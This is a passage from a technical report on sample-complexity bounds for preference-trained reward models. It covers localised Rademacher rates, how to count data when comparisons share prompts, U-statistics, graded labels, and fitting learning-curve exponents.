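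Network size also mattered less in the paper's simulations than the theory suggests. Luo and colleagues trained networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters on 16,384 comparisons, using ten-dimensional inputs. The regret of the resulting choices first fell and then rose as networks grew, but many architectures came close to the minimum. Training may restrict which functions a large network learns, and a bound that covers every function the network could represent does not account for this.

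### Two proofs that reach the faster rate

Sun and colleagues prove a bound with the faster exponent for multilayer networks on fixed embeddings, under suitable conditions. They measure error by a truncated KL risk, which caps the log-ratio of true to predicted probability at a constant. Without the cap, one confident wrong prediction could make the risk infinite. Up to a factor for depth and (log n)², the bound is of order

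n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

where β is the smoothness of the preference probabilities and α between 0 and 1 describes how rarely they come close to zero. At α = 1 the exponent is 2β/(2β+d), as in the localised calculation. At α = 0 it is β/(β+d), because the KL divergence near probability zero can grow in proportion to the error instead of its square. If the true reward differences are bounded, the probabilities stay away from zero and α = 1 is available.

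The proof follows work by Bos and Schmidt-Hieber on classification with deep networks. Their argument covers the class at one scale and applies Bernstein's inequality to the centres of the cover. Because the truncated log-ratio satisfies a variance condition, this gives the fast rate without a fixed point or a chain of covers. Using a single cover weakens the bound only slightly here, since the entropy of a network of fixed size grows only logarithmically as the scale shrinks.

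Sun and colleagues require only that the training loss be within a tolerance of the global minimum, where the tolerance is of the same order as the risk bound. This is more realistic than assuming exact minimisation, but it is hard to verify for a large network. The constants are again too large for direct use. With α = 1, β = 2, d = 8 and a million comparisons, the stated factors already give about 15 for each layer of depth.

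Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use localisation explicitly. Their model gives each response a mean reward and a variance to represent disagreement between people. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The model therefore also uses two "anchor" labels for individual responses, one recording whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold.

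For functions of smoothness β on d fixed features, they fit splines with q basis functions. If ν is the weight of the anchor loss, their bound on the root-mean-square error of the mean and log standard deviation is of order

√(1 + 1/ν)·q^(−β/d) + (1/ν)·√(q/n_pref) + √(q/n_anc),

where n_pref and n_anc are the numbers of comparisons and anchor records. With a fixed ν and the best q, the squared error is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes.

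The proof peels the candidates into shells by their distance from the truth, much as Bartlett and colleagues do, and uses chaining within each shell. The chaining step uses a cover in population distance, which can fail, as it does for the memorising class. For stable spline bases the step can be repaired, because sample and population distances agree up to constants once n is large enough compared with q.

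All of the curvature in this proof comes from the anchor labels. For comparisons, the proof uses only the fact that the loss has nonnegative excess risk. The theorem is therefore not evidence that comparisons alone give the fast rate, and more comparisons cannot compensate for too few anchors. The bound also depends on ν, which Fang and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.01 in their simulations. At those values and with equal sample sizes, the comparison term in the bound is 100 to 1,000 times the anchor term.

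The shell argument also works for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward with one score per response. If |g| ≤ M and the true reward is smooth, the curvature σ′(M)/2 of the logistic loss can replace the anchor curvature. For splines on fixed features, comparisons alone then give a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for the reward differences. The curvature is still available for trained features, but the rewards are no longer linear in the parameters, so the proof needs a new bound on the local complexity.

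## Counting the data when comparisons share prompts or responses

All the rates so far depend on n, the number of independent comparisons. Many preference datasets have several times more rows than any n for which the proofs hold. How large the gap is depends on how the developer collected the data. Three designs are common:

- Fresh pairs: every label has its own prompt and its own two responses.
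- Ranked groups: a person ranks k responses to one prompt, and the developer splits the ranking into k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Nine responses give 36 pairs.
- Scored items: every response has its own score, and the developer forms pairs by comparing scores. A thousand items give 499,500 pairs.

With fresh pairs, n is the number of labels. In the other two designs, the pairs depend on each other, so the proofs do not apply directly.

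### Ranked groups

The theorem of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson still applies if we treat a prompt and all its pairs as one record. The loss of a record is the average logistic loss over its pairs. The records are independent, and the average has the same range as a single loss. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the variance constant B does not grow. The Rademacher average has one random sign per prompt. Moving the average over pairs outside the supremum can only increase the Rademacher average, and if the pairs are in random order, each remaining term is the Rademacher average for one comparison per prompt. Every bound from the previous sections therefore holds with n equal to the number of prompts.

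This count is safe but can be pessimistic, because 36 pairs do contain more information than one. Suppose the nine responses are equally good, so that the ranking is a random order. Response a then beats both b and c with probability 1/3, whereas with independent labels the probability would be 1/4. Two labels that share a response therefore have a correlation of 1/3 in size, and labels without a common response are independent. Working through these correlations, a logistic fit to all the pairs is as precise, over many rankings, as a fit to

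3k(k − 1)/(2(k + 1))

independent labels per ranking. This is 10.8 for nine responses and 3.6 for four, so counting 36 pairs overstates the data by a factor of 3.3.

That calculation covers only the randomness of the labels. Losses on one prompt may also be similar because the prompt is unusually hard or easy. If the loss differences on two pairs from the same prompt have an average correlation of ρ, then the average over m pairs has the same variance as an average over m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. When ρ = 0.1, for example, 36 pairs from one prompt count as 8 independent pairs, and adding more pairs from that prompt can never raise the count above 10.

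### Scored items and U-statistics

The average of a function over all pairs from n independent items is a U-statistic. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, study rules that predict which of two items scores higher, and choose the rule with the fewest errors over all pairs. The items come from a single pool, so in reward learning this setup fits many responses to one prompt, or responses to different prompts if their scores are comparable.

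The simplest analysis splits the items into n/2 disjoint pairs, which are independent. In the global bound this is all one gets, because the Rademacher average there runs over n/2 disjoint pairs even when the fit uses all of them. A sharper analysis needs the Hoeffding decomposition. Let q(z,z′) be the loss difference between a candidate rule and the best possible rule on the pair (z,z′), and let Λ be its mean, the excess risk. Let h(z) be the average of q(z,Z′) over a random second item, minus Λ. Then

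q(z,z′) = Λ + h(z) + h(z′) + w(z,z′),

which defines w as whatever is left. Averaging over all pairs gives

estimate − Λ = (2/n) Σ h(Zᵢ) + W,

where W is the average of w.

The first term is an ordinary average over n independent items. The second term, W, is called degenerate because w has mean zero whenever we fix one of its two items. The values of w on two different pairs are therefore uncorrelated, even if the pairs share an item. So W varies like an average of n(n − 1)/2 uncorrelated terms, and its typical size is about 1.4/n times the standard deviation of w. With n = 1,000 and standard deviations of 0.3 for both h and w, the first term is about 0.019 and W is about 0.0004.

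This holds for one fixed candidate, but the fitted rule depends on the data, so the proof must bound W for all candidates at once. Clémençon and colleagues derive a concentration inequality for this purpose. If the class has VC dimension V (the largest number of pairs that its rules can order in every possible pattern), the largest |W| is of order (V + log(1/δ))/n. That is already the fast rate. Minimising the error over all pairs is then nearly the same as minimising an average of n independent terms, and the fixed-point method applies to that average. If Var h ≤ cΛ^α for every rule in the class, the excess risk is of order

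(V log(n/δ)/n)^(1/(2−α)),

plus twice the excess risk of the best rule in the class. The factor of two can be any constant above one, at the price of a larger constant in the main term.

### Why all pairs can beat disjoint pairs

The variance condition now applies to h instead of q, and h can have much lower variance. Suppose each item is either good or bad, and the probability η that an item is good is uniform on [0, 1]. Take a candidate that divides [0, 1] into blocks of width t and reverses the order within each block. It disagrees with the best rule on a fraction t of all pairs, but its excess risk is only t²/3 because the pairs it gets wrong are close in quality.

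The loss difference on a single pair has variance of about t/3, which is 1/t times the excess risk, so no constant bounds the ratio of variance to excess risk for all t. But each item shares its block with only a fraction t of the others, so h has variance of at most t², or three times the excess risk. At t = 0.01, the ratio is about 100 for a single pair and at most 3 for h.

The general proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the same way. It requires the average of |η(x) − η(X′)|^(−α) over a random second item to stay below a constant for every x. If η has a bounded density, this holds for every α below 1, and the rate can come arbitrarily close to 1/n. Noisy scores satisfy a similar condition if their expected values have a bounded density and the noise variance is bounded. With disjoint pairs, the same reasoning gives the 1/n rate only if η(x) and η(x′) always differ by a minimum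 amount, which is possible only when η takes discrete values. For a bounded density, the low-noise calculation with α = ½ gives n^(−2/3). With 10,000 items, which form 5,000 disjoint pairs, the two rates are 0.0001 and 0.0034, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The gain is smaller for the logistic loss because its curvature already gives the variance condition on a single pair. Using all pairs instead of n/2 disjoint ones divides the variance of the estimate by about Var q/(2 Var h), which is at least 1. This improves the constant but not the exponent.

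Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026), in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, use the decomposition to predict quantiles of the similarity between two face images, with a rate of log(n)/n. This fast rate comes from the variance condition, and they stress that it does not come from having about n² pairs. Each item appears in n − 1 of the pairs, so for a fixed candidate the average over all pairs still fluctuates on the order of 1/√n. They regard the variance condition as special to the pairwise setting, but its constant is the one that a curvature argument gives for a single pair, so independent pairs should reach the same rate.

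### A subset of pairs is usually enough

Ten thousand items form 50 million pairs, which is too many for most training runs. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2016), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, instead draw P pairs at random, with replacement, from the full set. The result is an incomplete U-statistic, whose variance is

(1 − 1/P)·(variance with all pairs) + (variance of one pair)/P.

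For a similar amount of computation, spreading the pairs over many items estimates the average loss more precisely than using every pair among a few items. Suppose the loss on one pair has variance 0.25 and its average over the second item has variance 0.05. The standard error of the average loss is 0.0045 with all 50 million pairs and 0.0067 with 10,000 random pairs. Using all 9,870 pairs among just 141 items takes nearly as much computation as the 10,000 random pairs, but the standard error is 0.038.

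A number of pairs proportional to n is enough to keep the 1/√n rate, up to logarithmic factors. For the fast rate, the paper's theorem requires about n^(2/(2−α)) pairs, which is about 215,000 when α = ½ and n = 10,000. At α = 1 the requirement is of order n², so there is no saving over using all pairs.

That requirement arises because the proof allows for an error of order 1/√P from the random choice of pairs for every candidate, however close the candidate is to the best one. The requirement is far too strict for the logistic loss, since even n/2 disjoint pairs give a rate of 1/n. The error from sampling pairs shrinks in that case as the candidate approaches g°.

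### Local Rademacher averages for ranking with kernels

Lei and Shi (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*, combine the Hoeffding decomposition with local Rademacher averages. The candidate functions f(x,x′) change sign when the two items swap, so the class allows cycles, like the general preference models discussed earlier. The proof has to measure the entropy of the class in two ways, averaging one of the two items over its distribution for the main term and using the observed pairs for the degenerate term.

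With squared loss and a best function of smoothness β, the excess risk is of order n^(−β/(β+D)), up to logarithms, where n is the number of items and D is their intrinsic dimension. D is smaller than the number of features if the items lie on a lower-dimensional surface. For β = 2 and 10,000 items, the rate is 0.01 when D = 2 and 0.22 when D = 10.

The exponent is the usual one for a function of 2D inputs, because f takes two items. A difference of rewards involves only one function of D inputs, for which the usual rate is n^(−2β/(2β+D)), or 0.002 in the example. Allowing cycles therefore makes the rate five times larger in the example. Lei and Shi give rates for the hinge and squared losses but not for the logistic loss.

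### Several scored responses per prompt

Reward data usually fall between these designs, with many prompts and a few responses to each. Lee and colleagues analyse this case when every response has a numerical reward. They compare pointwise fitting, which predicts each observed reward, with pairwise fitting, which predicts the difference between the observed rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both use squared loss, and pairwise fitting uses all pairs within each prompt.

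Their complexity measure treats a prompt as one block. Let L(f) be the expected loss of a candidate f, let L̂(f) be its average loss over the sampled prompts, and let f° be the candidate used as the reference. The localised block-offset modulus Ψ(r) is the largest value of

[L(f) − L(f°)] − [L̂(f) − L̂(f°)] − λQ̂(f − f°)

among candidates with L(f) − L(f°) ≤ r. The quantity Q̂ is a mean square over the sampled prompts, as in the offset Rademacher complexity, and λ can be zero.

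The fixed-point inequality then has a short proof. Suppose the fitted f̂ satisfies L̂(f̂) − L̂(f°) ≤ −λQ̂(f̂ − f°), and ψ(r) ≥ Ψ(r) for every r. Write r̂ for the excess risk of f̂. Since f̂ is one of the candidates in the supremum at radius r̂, and the terms after the first bracket add up to at least zero for f̂, we have r̂ ≤ Ψ(r̂) ≤ ψ(r̂). The excess risk is therefore at most the largest r with r ≤ ψ(r). The proof needs no random signs or peeling, but we still have to find ψ.

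For a finite class, Lee and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality to each candidate, treating each prompt as one observation, and add up the failure probabilities. In the pointwise case, the noise variance σ² is divided by the number of responses per prompt, because noise averages out within a prompt. Adding responses per prompt does not reduce the differences between prompts.

Theorem 3.1 makes the two scales explicit. Let n_prompt be the number of prompts and n_resp the total number of responses. Candidate rewards are at most s_max in absolute value, and observed rewards are at most y_max. If some candidate equals the true reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean squared error of the pairwise fit, after centring rewards within each prompt, is at most

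(8/3)·[7s_max²/n_prompt + (12σ² + 8·s_max·y_max)/n_resp]·log(2 × number of candidates/δ).

The table evaluates the bound for 1,000 candidates with s_max = 1, y_max = 2, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Prompt term | Response term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

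Collecting ten times as many responses to the same prompts nearly halves the bound, while collecting ten times as many prompts divides it by ten. Using the first row's 60,000 pairs in both denominators would give a bound of 0.016, too small by a factor of 2.4.

The prompt term reflects a real limit of the data. Suppose two candidates differ only on one prompt in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts then contains no such prompt with probability 0.37, and if so, we cannot tell the candidates apart however many responses we collect for the sampled prompts.

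For pointwise fitting, the bound contains twice the squared error of the best candidate, including any error due to a prompt-only term. Pairwise fitting removes the error due to the prompt-only term. It also moves the product s_max·y_max from the prompt term to the response term, which should help when observed rewards have a much wider range than the candidates. This second benefit appears only with six or more responses per prompt, when the coefficient of s_max·y_max/n_prompt is smaller for pairwise fitting than for pointwise fitting. With four responses per prompt, the coefficient is 5.3 for pairwise fitting and 4 for pointwise fitting.

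### Linear rewards

For linear rewards, neither method is always better. If the feature differences within prompts span d dimensions, the leading term for pairwise fitting is of order σ²d/n_resp. There is no term of order 1/n_prompt because a coefficient learned on some prompts applies to all the others, provided the sample has enough prompts to cover all directions of the features. With d = 100, σ = 1 and 10,000 prompts with four responses each, the leading term is 0.0025. Counting all 60,000 pairs would again be too optimistic, since three of the six differences among four rewards determine the other three.

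Pointwise fitting is biased if the true reward contains a prompt-only term that the features cannot represent. Otherwise, it can be much more precise than pairwise fitting. In an example from the paper, the reward is θ(1 + A), where A is 1 for a rare type of response and 0 otherwise. If 1% of responses are of the rare type, only 2% of pairs have different values of A, and the other pairs provide no information about θ. Pointwise fitting uses every response to estimate θ, and the variance of its estimated reward differences is at least 100 times smaller.

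Lee and colleagues also trained linear rewards on frozen language-model features, using 800 prompts and numerical rewards from three existing reward models. With 64 or more responses per prompt, pairwise fitting had lower regret (the loss in reward from choosing responses with the fitted model) for all three. At 512 responses, regret was 10% to 24% lower.

These data are all numerical rewards rather than binary choices, and Lee and colleagues leave the logistic loss as an open problem. If a different person labels each pair, a similar split is plausible for a well-specified Bradley–Terry model, with label noise averaging over all labels and variation between prompts averaging only over prompts. For binary choices, though, the earlier argument justifies counting only the prompts.

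### Which n to enter in a bound

The safe choice for n is the number of independent groups. This is the number of labels for fresh pairs, the number of prompts for ranked groups, and half the number of items for scored items from one pool (or all of them, in a bound that uses the Hoeffding decomposition). Ranking four responses to each of 10,000 prompts gives 60,000 comparisons, but n is 10,000. A bound with a separate term for label noise could reasonably use about 36,000 in that term. If many prompts come from the same conversation, or one person labelled hundreds of them, the independent group may be the conversation or the person.

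A developer can check the choice of what to count by measuring error on two test sets. One contains randomly held-out pairs whose prompts also appear in training, and the other contains only pairs from prompts the model has never seen. If the error is clearly higher on the new prompts, the model has learned things that apply only to the training prompts, and a bound based on the number of pairs is too optimistic.

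With rankings, accuracy on held-out pairs can easily exceed accuracy on new prompts. Suppose a model memorises every training ranking and learns nothing else. If one of the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses is held out, the other 35 determine its label whenever a third response ranks between the two, which is true for 28 of the pairs. If the model guesses on the other 8 pairs and on new prompts, its accuracy is 89% on held-out pairs but only 50% on new prompts.

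Finding no gap is weaker evidence. Pairs from one prompt can still have correlated errors, so the standard error of the held-out loss should also be computed with each prompt as one observation.

### Ties and graded labels

A graded label can add information without adding a comparison. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each label a value Z between 0 and 1, with ½ for a tie, and use the loss

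−Z·log σ(g) − (1 − Z)·log σ(−g).

They assume that the average of Z on a comparison equals the true preference probability η. To make this more likely to hold, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

Under this assumption, graded labels never have a larger Rademacher complexity than binary ones. The proof treats a binary label as a graded label plus mean-zero noise. The loss is linear in Z, and adding such noise inside a supremum cannot lower the supremum's expected value. The theorem concerns the global Rademacher average and independent records, so it does not by itself give a faster rate.

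Graded labels can greatly reduce label noise. If η = 0.6, a binary label has variance 0.24. An annotator who reports a tie 80% of the time and a clear preference for the better response otherwise produces labels with the same mean but a variance of 0.04. In a well-specified model, one such label provides about as much information as six binary labels. But if everyone reported a tie on this comparison, the mean would be 0.5 and the fitted reward difference would be biased towards zero. Graded labels also leave the variation between prompts unchanged, so they cannot replace new prompts.

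Liu and colleagues tested the idea with labels simulated by a large reward model. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on a separate benchmark was 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The simulation satisfied the assumption about averages by construction, so these gains don't show that human grades satisfy it.

In a second experiment, they varied the share of ties among 32,768 training comparisons. Replacing a quarter of the clear preferences with ties reduced the Llama model's cross-entropy against the large model's preference probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33, but hardly changed benchmark accuracy. A tie penalises any large reward difference, so it counteracts the unlimited growth of rewards on unanimous labels. With only ties, the cross-entropy was 0.693, the value for a model that gives every response the same reward.

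## Computing the bound from data and checking it against learning curves

The fixed point r* depends on the distribution of comparisons, which is unknown. Bartlett and colleagues replace r* with a quantity computed from the observed comparisons, which makes the constants in the bound larger. Whether real reward models improve at the predicted rate has to be tested empirically, and the few published learning curves do not show a 1/n rate.

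### Removing the unknown distribution

The distribution enters the local Rademacher average in two places: the average runs over all possible datasets, and the ball contains the functions with Pf² ≤ r. Theorem 4.1 replaces the first with an average over the random signs alone, keeping the records fixed, and the second with the ball Pₙf² ≤ 2r. Write R̂ for this average over signs and t for log(1/δ). For functions with values in [−1, 1], the theorem requires a sub-root function with

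ψ̂(r) ≥ c₁·R̂{f in star(F, 0) : Pₙf² ≤ 2r} + c₂t/n,

where c₁ = 2·max(10, B) and c₂ = c₁ + 11. The fixed point r̂* of ψ̂ then takes the place of r* in the star-hull version of Theorem 3.3. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. One δ covers the step from R to R̂, another covers the change of ball, and the last comes from Theorem 3.3 itself. The data determine only the complexity term, so the user still has to supply B and M and to justify the assumption of independent records.

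Theorem 4.2 limits how much this substitution can cost. If r* is the fixed point of the local average of the star hull (without the factor B) and is not too small, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

r* ≤ r̂* ≤ 9(1 + c₁)²·r*.

The factor is 3,969 for B ≤ 10 and about 4,100 for the logistic loss with M = 1, where B is 10.2. Much of it comes from c₁, which is squared. Setting c₁ = 20 and doubling the radius alone make the estimated fixed point of a d-dimensional class about 800 times the true one. The estimate therefore has the right rate but can be far too large.

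Theorem 4.1 is not yet enough for excess risk, because the loss differences ℓ(g) − ℓ(g°) contain the unknown g°. Theorem 5.4 solves this by centring the ball on the fitted function ĝ:

ψ̂(r) = c₁·R̂{g in G : Pₙ(g − ĝ)² ≤ c₃r} + c₂t/n.

The proof uses Corollary 5.3 and the variance condition to show that ĝ lies close to g°. By the triangle inequality, a large enough ball around ĝ then contains the ball around g°. The class must be convex so that it is star-shaped around every member, including ĝ, which depends on the data. The theorem therefore does not generally cover networks with trained features.

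For the logistic loss with M = 1, c₃ is about 3,200. The mean squared distance between any two members of the class is at most 4, so the ball contains the whole class unless r is below 0.00125. At 95% confidence, the term c₂t/n alone keeps r̂* above 0.00125 until n reaches about 110,000. With the printed constants, the "local" bound is therefore global for any smaller dataset. At n = 100,000, the bound is 0.11 even for a class with a single candidate, whose excess risk is zero.

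### The calculation for a reward head

For linear rewards on frozen features, Lemma 6.6 of the paper bounds the average over signs by a formula in the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The entries of this matrix are the inner products of the feature differences, divided by n. The formula is the one given earlier for kernel classes, with sample eigenvalues in place of population ones. The bound holds for the given records with no failure probability. The calculation then has five steps.

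1. Compute the feature difference z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′) for each comparison. If several pairs share a prompt, keep one of them at random, so that n is the number of prompts.
2. Average the matrices zzᵀ over the records. This d × d matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the n × n Gram matrix and is much smaller when n is large. With d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, it has 17 million entries instead of 10 billion.
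3. If the weight vectors have length at most W, multiply each eigenvalue by 4W², because two weight vectors can differ by a vector of length 2W. Call the results λ̂ⱼ.
4. Set ψ(r) = √((2/n)·Σ min(r, λ̂ⱼ)).
5. Start from any r with ψ(r) ≤ r and replace r by ψ(r) until it stops changing.

Each step at least halves the logarithm of the ratio to the fixed point (Lemma 6.1), so seven steps starting from 1 come within 10% of a fixed point at 0.0001. Every iterate is an upper bound on the fixed point, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. The iteration is arithmetic on a known function and, unlike the earlier procedure of Koltchinskii and Panchenko, does not add to the failure probability.

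With W = ½, n = 100,000 and eigenvalues 1/j², the successive values are 1, 0.0057, 0.0017, 0.0013 and 0.0012. The first step gives the global value, 0.0057, and all the later improvement comes from localisation.

Corollary 6.7 gives a closed form that needs no iteration. Up to a constant, the fixed point is at most the smallest value, over h, of

h/n + √((1/n)·Σ λ̂ⱼ), with the sum over j > h.

This amounts to adding 1/n for each of the h largest directions and using the global bound for the rest. In the example, the best h is 29, which gives 0.0009.

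For pair accuracy, the paper reduces the calculation to training on altered labels. The local Rademacher average of the 0–1 loss equals ½ minus the lowest error that a candidate can achieve on coin-flip labels while keeping its error on the real labels below a limit. Theorem 6.3 bounds this average by minimising a weighted classification error repeatedly, with fresh coin flips each time. The minimisation has to be exact, because if training misses the best fit to the coin flips, the class's complexity is underestimated and the bound may be false.

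### Ranking designs and certifying them

Bartlett and colleagues suggest the eigenvalue bound as a heuristic for choosing a kernel. A developer could likewise use it to compare layers of a language model or limits on W. If one design has a smaller Σ min(r, λ̂ⱼ) than another at every r, it also has the smaller fixed point, whatever the constants are.

If the two sums cross, the constants can change the ranking. Multiplying ψ by c has the same effect as dividing n by c². Suppose one layer has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1/100 and another has eigenvalues 1/j². At ten million comparisons, the fixed points are 0.00002 and 0.00005, so the first layer looks better. Multiplying ψ by 20 changes them to 0.008 and 0.003, so the second looks better. A sensible check is to compute both fixed points at n and at n/400, and trust the ranking only if it is the same at both sample sizes.

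The fixed point also leaves out approximation error. Features that are zero on every comparison have a fixed point of zero and predict nothing, so a ranking also has to consider held-out loss.

To certify a particular reward head, held-out data give a much better number. Since ĝ has the lowest training loss, Pₙℓ(ĝ) ≤ Pₙℓ(g°), and g° is a fixed function, so its training loss is close to its expected loss. Hence

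excess risk ≤ held-out loss of ĝ − training loss of ĝ + two sampling errors.

With 100,000 training comparisons, 10,000 held-out ones and M = 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sum of the two sampling errors by 0.018 at 95% confidence. For a well-specified linear head with 4,096 features, the gap between held-out and training loss is about d/n = 0.041. Adding the two gives a certificate of about 0.06, compared with an actual excess risk of about 0.02 and a bound of 290 from Corollary 5.3. The certificate doesn't require B or a convex class, but it assumes that training reaches the minimum training loss, and any amount by which the loss exceeds that minimum has to be added to the bound. The sampling errors shrink only like 1/√n, so the certificate cannot demonstrate a fast rate.

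Smaller constants are possible in the theory itself. Bartlett and colleagues write that there is no reason to think their constants are optimal, and they expect that some additional effort would improve them greatly. For finite classes with squared loss, the fixed-point bound of Lee and colleagues has numerical constants of at most 32, and the direct calculation for linear rewards gave Bd/(4n). This report has no comparably small constant for a general class with the logistic loss.

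### A synthetic learning curve

The synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues is the cleanest published test of the rate because the true reward is known. They drew 16 random vectors with 128 coordinates and used them as both prompts and responses. A two-layer network maps each vector to eight numbers, and the true reward is the cosine similarity between the network's outputs for the prompt and the response. They trained a second network with the same architecture on the comparisons, using the Adam optimiser for 200 epochs. They chose among three learning rates using 2,048 validation comparisons and repeated everything with five random seeds.

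They built the misspecified version by shifting the preference probabilities around cycles of three responses, with up to 20 cycles per prompt. The closest Bradley–Terry model stays the same because each response in a cycle gains as much against one neighbour as it loses against the other.

The table shows the root-mean-square error of the reward in both versions. The fourth column gives an approximate upper limit on excess risk, calculated from the error in the well-specified version. The calculation uses the largest curvature of the loss and treats errors on different responses as unrelated. The last column is explained below.

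| Comparisons n | Error, well specified | Error, misspecified | Excess risk, well specified | 84/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.015 | 0.082 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.003 | 0.0013 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

In the well-specified version, the squared error falls about sixfold while n grows 1,024-fold. If it followed a power law, the exponent would be 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.05. In the misspecified version, the exponent is 0.36. Both exponents are well below 1, and even below the global bound's exponent of ½.

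This does not contradict either theorem, because a curve that starts far below an upper bound can fall more slowly than the bound and still stay below it. But the experiment does not support a 1/n rate either.

A shortage of data per parameter seems unlikely at the largest sample. The network has about 4,400 weights, but the rewards depend only on the angles among 16 vectors in eight dimensions, and at most 84 numbers determine those angles. That sample has more than 1,500 comparisons for each of these numbers.

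The classical limit for the excess risk of well-specified maximum likelihood is d/(2n), with d = 84 here. At 128 comparisons this formula gives 0.33, over 20 times the measured value. It doesn't apply at that sample size, because cosine similarities are bounded and a fit that has learned almost nothing already has a small excess risk. The flatness of the first few points is therefore unrelated to the asymptotic rate. The formula and the measurements agree around 8,000 comparisons. After that, the measured excess risk falls more slowly than the formula, which drops fourfold at each step, and at the largest sample it is roughly seven times the formula's value.

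Imperfect training is the most likely explanation for this last part. The theory concerns the network with the lowest training loss, and 200 epochs of Adam may not find it. The validation set is also too small to choose reliably between learning rates. When two fits differ in excess risk by 0.002, the measured difference in their losses on 2,048 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.0015.

Chance may also contribute. In the last step, the well-specified error hardly changes, while the misspecified error falls by 30%. The theory does not predict that misspecification helps, and the final errors of 0.098 and 0.073 differ by only about 1.4 standard errors.

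### Curves for larger reward models

Luo and colleagues do not vary the sample size, so their plots of regret against width and depth cannot be used to estimate an exponent in n. Their second experiment comes closer by weakening the labels. They replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose with the share replaced. If a person would prefer the better response with probability 0.9, replacing 80% of such probabilities lowers the average to 0.58. The margin over one half shrinks fivefold, so finding the better response takes at least 25 times as many comparisons. The experiment confirms that weaker labels need more data, but it does not measure a rate.

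Lee and colleagues vary only the number of labelled responses per prompt in their language-model curves, so the curves don't show the benefit of adding independent prompts.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the largest measured learning curves as a function of the number of comparisons, n. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of them. The curves show how much a policy improves, as scored by the 70-billion-parameter model, when it is optimised against the learned reward. This gain grows like √(log n), and the fit explains 97% to 99% of the variance. √(log n) rises by only 40% from the smallest dataset to the largest.

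They explain this as a selection problem. Each response has an independent Gaussian reward, and a response that is never compared has an expected reward equal to the overall mean. Comparisons therefore help only by identifying good responses among those compared, and the best of n Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by about √(2 log n) standard deviations.

The curves are good evidence about the returns to more preference data, but they do not measure the exponent of excess risk. Policy gain can keep growing slowly however fast the prediction error on comparisons shrinks. In the noiseless experiments, the large model determines every comparison, so no bounded reward fits the preferences, as with the error-free best-of-N judge. The 300,000 comparisons come from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each, so a bound based on the number of independent groups would use n = 1,000.

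*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that the validation loss of its reward models follows a power law in model size and in training compute, but neither curve isolates the effect of the number of comparisons.

### Fitting an exponent

The usual model for a learning curve is

L(n) = L∞ + A·n^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes only after subtracting L∞, and that the slope can differ from one range to another, so a fitted law describes only the range that produced it.

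Small errors in L∞ can change the fitted exponent substantially. Suppose the excess risk is exactly 100/n, or 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand comparisons. If the estimate of L∞ is too low by 0.005, the fitted exponent between the first and last points is 0.62 instead of 1. If it is too high by 0.0009, the exponent is 1.5. The misspecified experiment of Pukdee and colleagues shows the same effect in real measurements. The squared error in predicted probabilities, which includes a part that no reward can remove, falls with an exponent of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the squared reward error of the same networks.

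Using differences in loss between successive sample sizes avoids the need to estimate L∞. Under the power law, L∞ cancels and L(n) − L(10n) is proportional to n^(−α). In the example, the two differences are 0.09 and 0.009, which gives the correct exponent of 1.

These differences are small, so all the fitted models should be tested on the same held-out comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the average logistic loss of one model has a standard error of about 0.004, which is too large to detect an excess risk of 0.001. The difference in average loss between that model and the best one has a standard error of only about 0.0004, because the two models' losses are nearly equal on every comparison.

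The range of sample sizes should be fixed before looking at the curve, because the estimated slope depends on it. For the well-specified data above, the slope is 0.26 between the first and last points, 0.30 for a least-squares line through all six, and 0.42 between the points at 512 and 32,768. Reporting the slope of each segment shows this variation. Each sample size also needs several independently drawn datasets, sampled by prompt, and its own choice of learning rate and regularisation.

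With synthetic labels, one can also check directly whether training succeeded, because the true reward is known and its training loss is easy to compute. If the class contains that reward and the fitted model has a higher training loss, the optimiser has not found the minimum, and the learning curve does not measure the performance of empirical risk minimisation. A linear head is a useful control, because its training problem is convex and its excess risk should approach d/(2n). If the same procedure does not recover an exponent near 1 for the linear head once n is much larger than d, the measurement is faulty.

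## From comparison loss to reward error and policy regret

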